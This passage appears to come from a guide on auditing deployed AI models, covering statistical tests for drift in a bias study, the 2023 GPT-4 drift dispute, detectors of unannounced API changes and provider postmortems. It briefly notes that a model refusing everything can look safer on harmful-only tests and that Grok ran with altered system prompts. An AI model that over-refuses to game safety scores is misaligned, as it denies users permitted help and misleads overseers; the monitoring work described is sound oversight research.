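| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | below 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 1.000 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.294 | 1.000 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

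A *joint test* checks whether the nine effects together changed more than chance would explain. The result was F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005. F compares the observed changes with those expected from random variation, and would be close to 1 if nothing had changed. The 9 is the number of effects, and 35 is one less than the number of names. The p-value means that if no effect had really changed, differences this large would turn up about once in 200 tries.

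The joint test does not show which effects changed. Testing the nine effects separately, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, raises the risk of at least one false alarm to about 37 per cent if the tests are independent. Facchini corrected for this with the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on.

The first column of p-values treats every call as an independent observation. The second groups calls by founder name, because a model may react differently to particular names, and 150 calls about one Marie Martin are weak evidence about other French founders. The grouped test is stricter and is the right one for a claim about founders in general.

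When calls are counted individually, four of the nine changes remain significant after correction: the elite effect, the French effect and the two effects of university country. None remains significant when calls are grouped by name. The French effect comes closest, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.131 after. The fall in the elite effect is not significant by name even before correction (p = 0.084). So there is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but much weaker evidence for any particular change, including the fall from 0.47 to 0.37.

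The October repeat supports this reading. The elite effect moved by about 0.10 over the year and 0.01 over the following five weeks. The one-year change was at least four times the five-week change for four of the nine effects. For the female, Latinx and Kurdish effects, the one-year change was less than twice the five-week change, so ordinary variation between runs could explain it. These ratios are rough because each depends on a single repeat. A very small five-week change can also make a ratio very large.

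Facchini acknowledges settling on the joint test's hypothesis, that the effects would differ between the two years, only after collecting both sets of data. The result is therefore less convincing than the same p-value from a test chosen in advance.

### What the outputs cannot show about the cause

No log records which model answered in the first round, and the answers alone are not enough to determine whether OpenAI replaced GPT-4.1 or changed how it served the model. Facchini therefore does not claim to know the cause.

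In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot to grade an AI agent's work and measured how far the preferences the agent picked up on one kind of task carried over to another. In May 2026, the carryover was strong in all eight runs. In June, with the same snapshot name and procedure, it was exactly zero in all eight. Liu concluded that an unannounced update to the snapshot was the only plausible explanation.

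But Liu had reached the model through a reseller. On 27 June, Liu used a different service, and the same snapshot showed a strong effect again. A fault at the reseller or in the test software would explain these results at least as well as an update by OpenAI. A result of exactly zero in every run is a reason to check the test setup.

### Successor models and changes within five weeks

When a provider retires a model, an auditor's old result may not hold for its successor. Facchini compared four models with their successors, and the joint test found a difference in every pair. Only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day. The tests for the other three pairs were a year apart, so those differences may also reflect other things that changed during that year.

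The direction of the bias carried over. Founders from elite universities came out ahead in all sixteen runs on the original pitch, across five developers. The form of the bias was less stable. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded 30,435 euros more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only 9,403 euros more. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

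Safety scores also change between releases. In a small sample of open chat models, *The Moving Target* (2026) found that the change from one release to the next had a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points for safety scores and about 13 for fairness scores.

In Facchini's study, the elite effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks under the same model name, and the gap in euros nearly doubled. This change is significant even in the strict test by name (corrected p = 0.009). The model also gave one large amount, exactly 420,000 euros, in 28 per cent of its October answers, up from 5 per cent in September.

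The p-value accounts only for variation among the calls and names within the two runs, so this difference may not be drift. If the model's answers routinely shift from one day to the next, two runs on different days will often differ significantly, and only more repeats would reveal this. Facchini repeated the evaluation only once per model and leaves open whether Claude's change was a real step or noise. The joint result for GPT-4.1 has the same limitation, although noise is a less likely explanation there because the model was steady from September to October.

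Each model needs its own noise floor, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. Its elite effect halved in five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also varied between 0.27 and 0.42 across the two halves of the September run. Facchini interprets this as instability rather than drift. Judged by GPT-4.1's much lower noise floor, the drop would have looked like a clear change in the model.

The six pitches in October tested whether the bias depended on the business. The elite effect was positive and significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other five models, the largest pitch's effect was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. The pitches ran in a fixed order, so some of this variation could be change over time. Still, a new pitch may alter the result more than a year did for GPT-4.1, which is a strong reason to keep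 the prompts identical.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

A careful repeat can also measure a real change but lead to the wrong conclusion about it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Its most widely reported result came from the first version, in which the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

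The 500 numbers in the original test were all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argue that neither version was checking for divisors. The default answer had changed, and because the original test contained only primes, this looked like a loss of ability.

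Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test in a revised version of their paper that October. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The second figure is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer, which fits the objection. But the March version of GPT-4 had correctly identified about 70 per cent of the composites, so it was doing more than guessing "prime".

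The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30, while the revised paper drew from all composites in its range, including even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to recognise as composite. How much ability the March version had to lose depends on which set one considers the fairer test.

The June version had also stopped showing its working, although the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to 4. Without that line in the prompt, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent, so much of its advantage came from following the instruction.

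Narayanan and Kapoor use the dispute to distinguish *capability*, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, from *behaviour*, what it does given a particular prompt. They expect routine fine-tuning to change behaviour often and capability much less. The paper's coding test shows the difference. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52 to 10 per cent because the June version added formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed those marks, the share of correct programs instead rose from 52 to 70 per cent.

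Whether an auditor should measure changes in behaviour or capability depends on the claim. A claim that a model refuses certain requests is about behaviour, so a change in behaviour is enough to undermine it. A claim that a model cannot help with a dangerous task is about capability, and a lower score on the original prompts does little to support it, since a different prompt might still elicit the ability. Changes in behaviour also matter to ordinary users, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, software built around one way of answering can break even if the model's abilities are intact.

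A safety test that contains only harmful requests has much the same flaw as the all-prime test, because a model that starts refusing everything will appear to have improved. Including harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones helps reveal this, as including composite numbers does in the prime test.

The 2023 study included a simple noise floor by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the same opinion survey. The two runs differed on 2.8 per cent of answers for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27 per cent of answers changed, about four times the higher noise figure, so the change is hard to attribute to chance.

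### When a repeat finds no difference

Chen and colleagues also asked the models 100 sensitive questions that they were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June, a fourfold increase. If an auditor treats these as two separate samples, the difference is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A report of "no significant change" would be accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model was stable.

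A test may detect no change either because nothing changed or because the test was too small to detect the change. Facchini calculated the smallest change that the strict test by name had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. This was 0.18 for the elite effect, well above the measured change of 0.10, and between 0.26 and 0.35 for the effects of origin. The test was therefore likely to miss changes of the size that GPT-4.1 showed, and its high p-values are not evidence that the effects stayed the same.

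To support a claim of stability, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter for the claim. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out a rise as large as the margin and the other to check for a fall that large. The auditor can say that the result is stable within that margin only if the data rule out both.

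An effect can change detectably and still stay within the margin a test allows. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models' scores in the two languages differed by less than 10 percentage points. All 12 passed, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points.

GPT-4.1's elite effect is a similar case. Counted by call, it fell by 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 0.17. The interval excludes zero and lies below 0.20, so the effect changed, but by less than 0.20. Five of the nine effects passed Facchini's equivalence test with a margin of 0.20, and none passed with a margin of 0.10. For the Han Chinese and Kurdish effects, the tests established neither a change nor stability within 0.20, because the study was too small.

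The margin can decide the result, so it belongs in the plan along with the test. Facchini chose neither margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had declared a margin beforehand. A suitable margin also depends on what is at stake. A margin of ten percentage points may be reasonable for puzzles, but if a model answers 2 per cent of dangerous requests, a margin of two points would allow that rate to double.

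Narrow margins require large tests. If both rounds use the same prompts, the number needed depends mainly on how often the two rounds disagree on individual prompts. Singh gives the standard formula, for a 5 per cent error rate and an 80 per cent chance of success:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²

Here p is the share of prompts on which the rounds disagree, and m is the margin. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median disagreement was 12 per cent. At that rate, a margin of two points requires about 1,855 prompts, and a margin of one point requires four times as many. These are minimums because they assume the true difference is zero. At the same rate, Larsen's 876 harmful prompts would support a margin of about three points.

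A model's average score can stay the same while its answers change. Singh found that two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on a set of 1,000 maths problems but disagreed on nearly 18 per cent of them, with each version right on many that the other got wrong. Likewise, a deployed model's refusal rate could stay the same if it began to answer some dangerous requests that it used to refuse and to refuse an equal number that it used to answer. An auditor can detect this by counting the changes in each direction and reading the newly answered requests, some of which may be far more dangerous than the ones the model now refuses.

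## Detecting unannounced changes between evaluations

An auditor who tests a system in March and again in September learns only how it behaved on those two dates. If the provider alters the system in May and undoes the change in July, both tests measure the same version and the auditor finds no drift. People who used the system in June had a version that the auditor never tested.

Faults and unauthorised edits often begin and end between evaluations, because providers tend to reverse them once they notice. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The same year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks.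 At their peak, they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

More frequent testing would help, but full evaluations cost too much to run often. The DailyBench project ran a reduced set of standard benchmarks on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day, and its developer stopped after 40 days. At the same price per model, monitoring 189 services, as one of the studies below did, would cost about $69,000 a year. A safety evaluation could easily cost more, since a person or a model has to grade the answers.

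Researchers have therefore built cheaper detectors that test only whether the probabilities of a system's outputs have changed. An auditor can run one every hour or every day and run the full evaluation only when the detector flags a possible change.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of answers to the same prompts. The reference sample can come from the published weights of an open model, or from the same API at an earlier date. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the test finds the share of positions at which both have the same token. The statistic is a form of *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

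MMD = (average match within the old sample) + (average match within the new sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

Suppose two old answers match at 30 per cent of positions on average, as do two new answers, while an old and a new answer match at 25 per cent. The statistic is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. To check whether 0.10 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If very few shuffles give a value that high, the system has probably changed.

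Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had quantised or watermarked (made to put a hidden statistical pattern in their text). With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent. They then spent less than a dollar per audit to test 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

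Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got much weaker results. The test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually only about 5 per cent, which is also how often it would flag an unchanged model. They also found large distances between copies of the same model at reputable hosts, and concluded that differences in serving software can produce false results. This is a serious objection for an auditor checking whether a host runs the right model, but it matters less to one following a single service over time, because a switch to new serving software is a change worth knowing about.

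### Log-probability tracking

Comparing text is inefficient because an answer shows which token the model picked but not how likely the alternatives were. Suppose the probability of a particular first word falls from 60 to 58 per cent. An auditor who sees only the words would need roughly 9,500 answers from each date to detect this reliably. Some APIs, however, return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so the auditor can see the change directly as a fall from −0.51 to −0.54.

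These numbers still vary a little between identical requests, because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests and on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average them. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in return, and repeats this on both dates. The statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appear in the returned lists, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i before and after. Shuffling the samples again shows how large S would be by chance.

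The prompt "x" is enough because fine-tuning or quantising a model typically alters all its weights, which shifts the probabilities even on prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change. Prompts of about 33 tokens did only about one percentage point better. The main drawback is limited access, since only 23 per cent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

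### B3IT and near-tied answers

Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) needs only the text a model returns. It uses *border inputs*, Chauvin and colleagues' term for prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely.

A model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If only tokens A and B are serious candidates, A leads B by g, and the temperature is T, then the probability of A is

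P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose a small update to the model raises A's lead by 0.01:

| Prompt | A's lead | P(A) at T = 1 | P(A) at T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, before the update | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Tied, after the update | 0.01 | 50.2% | 99.995% |
| Clear favourite, before | 2.00 | 88.1% | 100% |
| Clear favourite, after | 2.01 | 88.2% | 100% |

At low temperature, a tiny update to the model makes one output nearly certain on a prompt where two were equally likely, but has no visible effect on a prompt without such a tie. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and small variations between identical requests make them fairly common in practice.

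The auditor first sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. A later check sends five of these prompts three times each, for 15 requests in all.

The simplest rule raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample and not in the other. With only three new answers per prompt, this rule would often raise false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers agree a quarter of the time even if the model is unchanged, and with five such prompts this happens at least once in about three checks out of four. The experiments instead used the *total variation distance*, averaged over the prompts. For each prompt, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new share. If the reference was half A and half B and all three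 new answers are A, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. With five evenly split prompts and an unchanged model, the average reaches 0.5 only if every prompt gives three identical answers, which happens about once in a thousand checks.

### The smallest changes these methods detect

To compare detectors, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that alters open models by graded amounts. It fine-tunes them for between 1 and 512 steps, removes some of their weights, or adds random noise to them. The first version produced 58 variants of each of five models. The score is the *AUC*, the probability that a detector's statistic is higher for an altered model than for the original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

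| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers had removed only about a thousandth of a model's weights. To reach the same AUC, they had to remove a sixteenth of the weights for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on. One LoRA step changed a model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

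Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models and a wider range of alterations, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. B3IT scored 0.90 at $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 at the same cost and reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

These results come from models with at most nine billion parameters, which the researchers ran themselves. TinyChange includes only changes to model weights, so a high score does not show how well a detector would notice a new system prompt or safety filter.

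### What monitoring of commercial services found

For more than four months from mid-2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 services from ten providers. They identified 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, or 0.86 per service per year of observation. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored.

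Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. In June and July 2025 the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The changes found in the B3IT study are somewhat better confirmed. The study checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model on 29 January 2026. Two others involved a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected the same model on 23 January, but its changelog is weak evidence of what the other companies did.

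B3IT is becoming harder to use because it needs a low temperature and some new models ignore temperature settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model does this, and OpenRouter gives the same warning for Claude Opus 4.7. An API restriction has also hindered log-probability tracking. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, although its own API still allowed one.

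A newer method may suit current models better. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, then compare the frequency of each choice with a stored reference. One check takes 250 requests and cost $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models they priced, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Daily checks would cost about $1 to $18 a year. They designed the method to catch a host that substitutes one model for another, and did not test it on changes as small as those in TinyChange.

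### What an alarm does not show

An alarm gives the approximate date of a change in the system's outputs, but it does not show that the system's safety behaviour has changed. In December 2025, a monitoring service run by Leshin, Shah and colleagues flagged a change at the host Parasail (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026). Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware provider. The model may have refused exactly the same requests after the switch.

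The size of the statistic isn't enough to answer the question either. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between services with the difference in their scores on a coding test, and found that distance accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in that difference. There is no obvious reason to expect a closer link with refusals.

A change that matters for safety can also leave the detector's readings unchanged. A filter that acts only on dangerous requests will probably let "x" through, so a detector of this kind might well have missed Fable 5's new filter. Monitoring an API may not reveal a change to the consumer product either. The altered Grok prompts reached users on X, and an auditor querying xAI's API could have missed all three incidents.

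Changes to the system prompt on the monitored route are easier to catch, but they are not caught dependably. Miao and colleagues altered settings and system prompts without changing the model. Under small alterations, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed their test at least 69 per cent of the time. DeepSeek Flash almost never passed when they asked for a different answer style or format.

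Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. If a fault affected 16 per cent of requests at random, only two or three of B3IT's 15 requests would be affected on an average day. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows that the number of requests needed to detect a change is roughly inversely proportional to the share affected. When 30 per cent of requests went to a different model, the paper's method detected the change 85 per cent of the time, but that figure applies only to pairs of models the method could already tell apart well.

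An auditor can cover some of these gaps by monitoring safety behaviour directly. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes applying the same kind of alarm to any score that matters for the task, including refusals. Sending a small fixed set of harmful and harmless requests each week through both the API and the chat page would cost more than sending "x" but would be much more likely to catch a new filter.

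### Setting the alarm threshold

Every check can raise a false alarm, so hourly monitoring at the usual 5 per cent significance level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a system that never changes. An auditor who will accept one a year needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 8,760 for hourly checks, or 1 in 365 for daily checks.

Xie writes the general rule as

τ = the first time t at which W_t > b

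where W_t is the detection statistic at time t, b is the threshold and τ is the time of the alarm. A higher b means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before the auditor notices a real change. To choose b, the auditor can run the detector for a few quiet weeks, measure its noise floor on that particular service, and set the threshold that gives the chosen false-alarm rate. A few weeks of data cannot establish a rate of 1 in 8,760 directly, so a wide margin is sensible.

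Chauvin and colleagues set a very wide margin for counting a change. Each hour they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them, and they counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. One step of fine-tuning is unlikely to do that, so the live monitoring was much less sensitive than the TinyChange results suggest and probably missed many small changes. Comparing neighbouring days also makes gradual drift hard to see, since each day looks much like the one before. Comparing against a fixed reference from the date of the audit avoids this.

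The auditor can also wait for a change to persist before counting it. In the B3IT study, a shift counted as a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This rule filters out blips, but it would also miss a fault fixed within three days, which an auditor might want to find.

Leshin and colleagues instead add up the evidence from successive checks until it passes a preset level. In their trials, a different model, a new version, new serving software and quantisation each set off an alarm at the next hourly check. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks. The approach works poorly on a service that is never steady. At the host DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 triggered an alarm, so an auditor could report that the service was unstable but could not date any one change.

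Before monitoring starts, the auditor should try the chosen rule on a known change, such as a deliberate switch between two snapshots. If the provider restricts outside testing, the auditor needs written permission that covers repeated automated requests.

### When an alarm has no entry in the change log

The auditor should first save the raw outputs and repeat the check immediately, since a temporary fault may disappear within hours. It also helps to send the same prompts to a second service whose outputs have been stable. If both services show a change at the same time, the most likely cause is the auditor's own software or the gateway between the auditor and the services.

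If the change is still in place, the next step is to repeat the safety evaluation, or at least the part that supports the audit's main claim. Only this shows whether the behaviour in question is different, and it is urgent because the provider may reverse the change. Until the results are in, the auditor has no direct evidence that the earlier finding still applies to the system now in service.

Meanwhile, the auditor can ask the provider what happened, giving the date, access route and model name. Parasail's reply shows that this sometimes works, but the replies from Lambda and Nebius suggest that it is unreliable. If the provider doesn't explain the change, the auditor can accurately record it in the audit file as an unexplained change in outputs on that date, alongside the result of the repeated evaluation.

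Monitoring then needs a new reference. B3IT may also need new prompts, because the old ties may have broken. The auditor should keep the old reference as well, since later outputs that match it again would suggest that the provider had undone the change.

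## Tracing a change in behaviour to a logged update

An alarm or a repeated test can show that a system's behaviour changed in a particular week. To find out why, the auditor has to check what the provider was doing to the system at the time. Providers sometimes do part of this work themselves and publish a *postmortem*, an account of what caused a failure and how the company fixed it. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have published postmortems on four failures in 2025 and 2026, with enough dates to work through each one.

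### One time axis for complaints, tests and changes

The auditor first puts user complaints, test results and logged changes on a single timeline, with all times converted to one time zone. An update that xAI made at 11 p.m. on 7 July in California, for example, happened on 8 July in London. The auditor can then rule out any change made after the behaviour first appeared.

An auditor then needs to know which users each change reached, and when. If a provider changes a setting on one subscription plan but people on every plan report the same problem, that change cannot explain all of the reports. The logged date is only the earliest date a user could have received the change, because providers often release changes gradually, and software on a user's own computer may update days later or never.

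The evidence that an update caused a problem is stronger if the problem started just after the update and stopped just after the provider reversed it, because coincidence is less likely to explain both. It is strongest if the auditor ran the same test before the update, while it was in place and after the reversal, and if nothing else changed on the same day. A fall in complaints is weaker evidence, because people also stop complaining when they hear that a fix is coming or when they cancel their subscriptions.

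Updates often overlap. Either of two updates can cause the same symptom, and one can be harmless until another is deployed. The most useful periods are therefore those when only one suspected update was active, or when it was active for only some users.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models. Anthropic began looking into complaints about the tool's quality in early March 2026. On 23 April it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it traced the complaints to three changes in the system around the models and said its API was unaffected.

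The first change was to the default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered it from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. The company's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter delays on most tasks, but Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

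On 26 March Anthropic changed its software to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made the software do this on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

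The third change, made on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of testing. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

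According to the postmortem, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April. But in Claude Code's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the entry for that date covers only Team and Enterprise subscribers and people who connect with an API key or through a cloud platform. Pro and Max subscribers got high effort back on 22 April, according to the log. That date is not in the postmortem, which lists all three issues as resolved by 20 April.

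If the log is right, this is what two subscribers would have experienced if both stayed on Opus 4.6, kept the default settings and always had the latest version:

| Dates in 2026 | Team subscriber | Max subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Medium effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort, caching fault | Medium effort, caching fault |
| 7–9 April | Caching fault | Medium effort, caching fault |
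| 10–15 April | None of the three | Medium effort |
| 16–19 April | Prompt line | Medium effort, prompt line |
| 20–21 April | None of the three | Medium effort |
| From 22 April | None of the three | None of the three |

As far as these three changes go, the two subscribers differed only in the effort setting between 10 and 15 April. An auditor with test results from both plans could compare them over those six days to measure the effect of the effort setting alone. If the auditor had read only the postmortem, they might have tested a Max account on 12 April, found little recovery, and wrongly concluded that the effort setting had not been the problem.

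The caching fault needs a different comparison because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The auditor could run the same task twice on one account on the same day, once without stopping and once with a break of more than an hour. An ordinary evaluation would never trigger the fault because it doesn't pause that long. An evaluation or change detector that used the API would have missed all three problems.

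The 3 per cent drop is weaker evidence than the rest. Removing a line and running the evaluation again is a small reversal test, which is the right kind of experiment. But Anthropic doesn't give the evaluation's size or noise floor, and it tested several lines on several evaluations, so some drops would appear by chance. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely, though both models presumably answered the same questions. Anthropic also says that the line had its harmful effect in combination with other changes to the prompt, which it doesn't name.

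### Other changes in the same weeks

The change log lists more possible causes than the postmortem discusses. On 4 March, the day of the effort change, Anthropic also removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from part of the service and moved the people who had chosen them to Opus 4.6. A day later it moved Sonnet 4.5 users on several plans to Sonnet 4.6. In mid-April it made Opus 4.7 the default on the Max and Team Premium plans, according to its weekly notes for Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026).

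The programmer Willison (2026) summed up the postmortem by writing that the models themselves "were not to blame", which fits Anthropic's account of the three faults. But an auditor can safely treat the weights as constant only for someone who used the same model throughout. A person who was moved to Opus 4.6 on 4 March got new weights and lower effort on the same day, so an auditor cannot tell from that person's complaint which change caused the problem.

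Some of the complaints also described a decline that began before any of the three changes. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public report based on 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions, according to VibecodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She estimated that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67 per cent by late February, too early for the effort change of 4 March to explain it.

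Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News, under the name bcherny, and described an earlier change that is not in the postmortem. On 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think. Cherny also pointed to a setting that hid the model's reasoning from users and from the transcripts stored on their computers, and thought this had probably influenced Laurenzo's analysis.

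If Cherny is right about the transcripts, part of the measured decline was a change in the record, not in the model. Transcripts alone cannot show how large that part was. Anthropic could work it out from a daily count of the reasoning tokens the model actually produced, and an auditor with access should request that count.

The log also has gaps. The 4 March entry describes medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", so a reader looking for warnings would have passed over it. The main entries for 26 March and 16 April mention neither the caching change nor the new prompt line. But the web page collapses its long lists of improvements and bug fixes, so the auditor has to read the full file before reporting an omission.

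### Three infrastructure faults in August and September 2025

In the Claude Code case, each change caused problems from the day it was released. Anthropic's infrastructure faults of the previous summer were harder to date because one of them was barely noticeable until an unrelated change made it worse.

On 5 August 2025 a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the error initially affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Users had complained since early August, but complaints jumped on 29 August. Anthropic did not immediately connect the jump to what it regarded as a standard change.

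An auditor who matched the jump to the nearest log entry would have blamed the adjustment of 29 August. Undoing that adjustment would have reduced the problem but not removed it, because the fault was already more than three weeks old. In such cases, it is more useful to ask what else in the system the new change could have made worse.

The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third, which the postmortem dates to both 25 and 26 August, came from an attempt to improve how Claude picks its next token. Engineers removed a workaround added in December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. This update would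 have looked like a bug fix in a change log, so skipping such entries would be a mistake.

The share of traffic affected differed widely between platforms. On Amazon Bedrock the routing error peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. If Vertex customers had complained as often as Anthropic's direct customers, the routing error could not have been the reason. The share also depends on whether requests or users are counted. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, nearly twice the peak share of requests. Their next messages were then likely to go there too, so a minority of users had a much worse experience than the average suggests.

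Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The engineers fixed the faults between 2 and 16 September, though the repair on Bedrock was still under way when the postmortem appeared.

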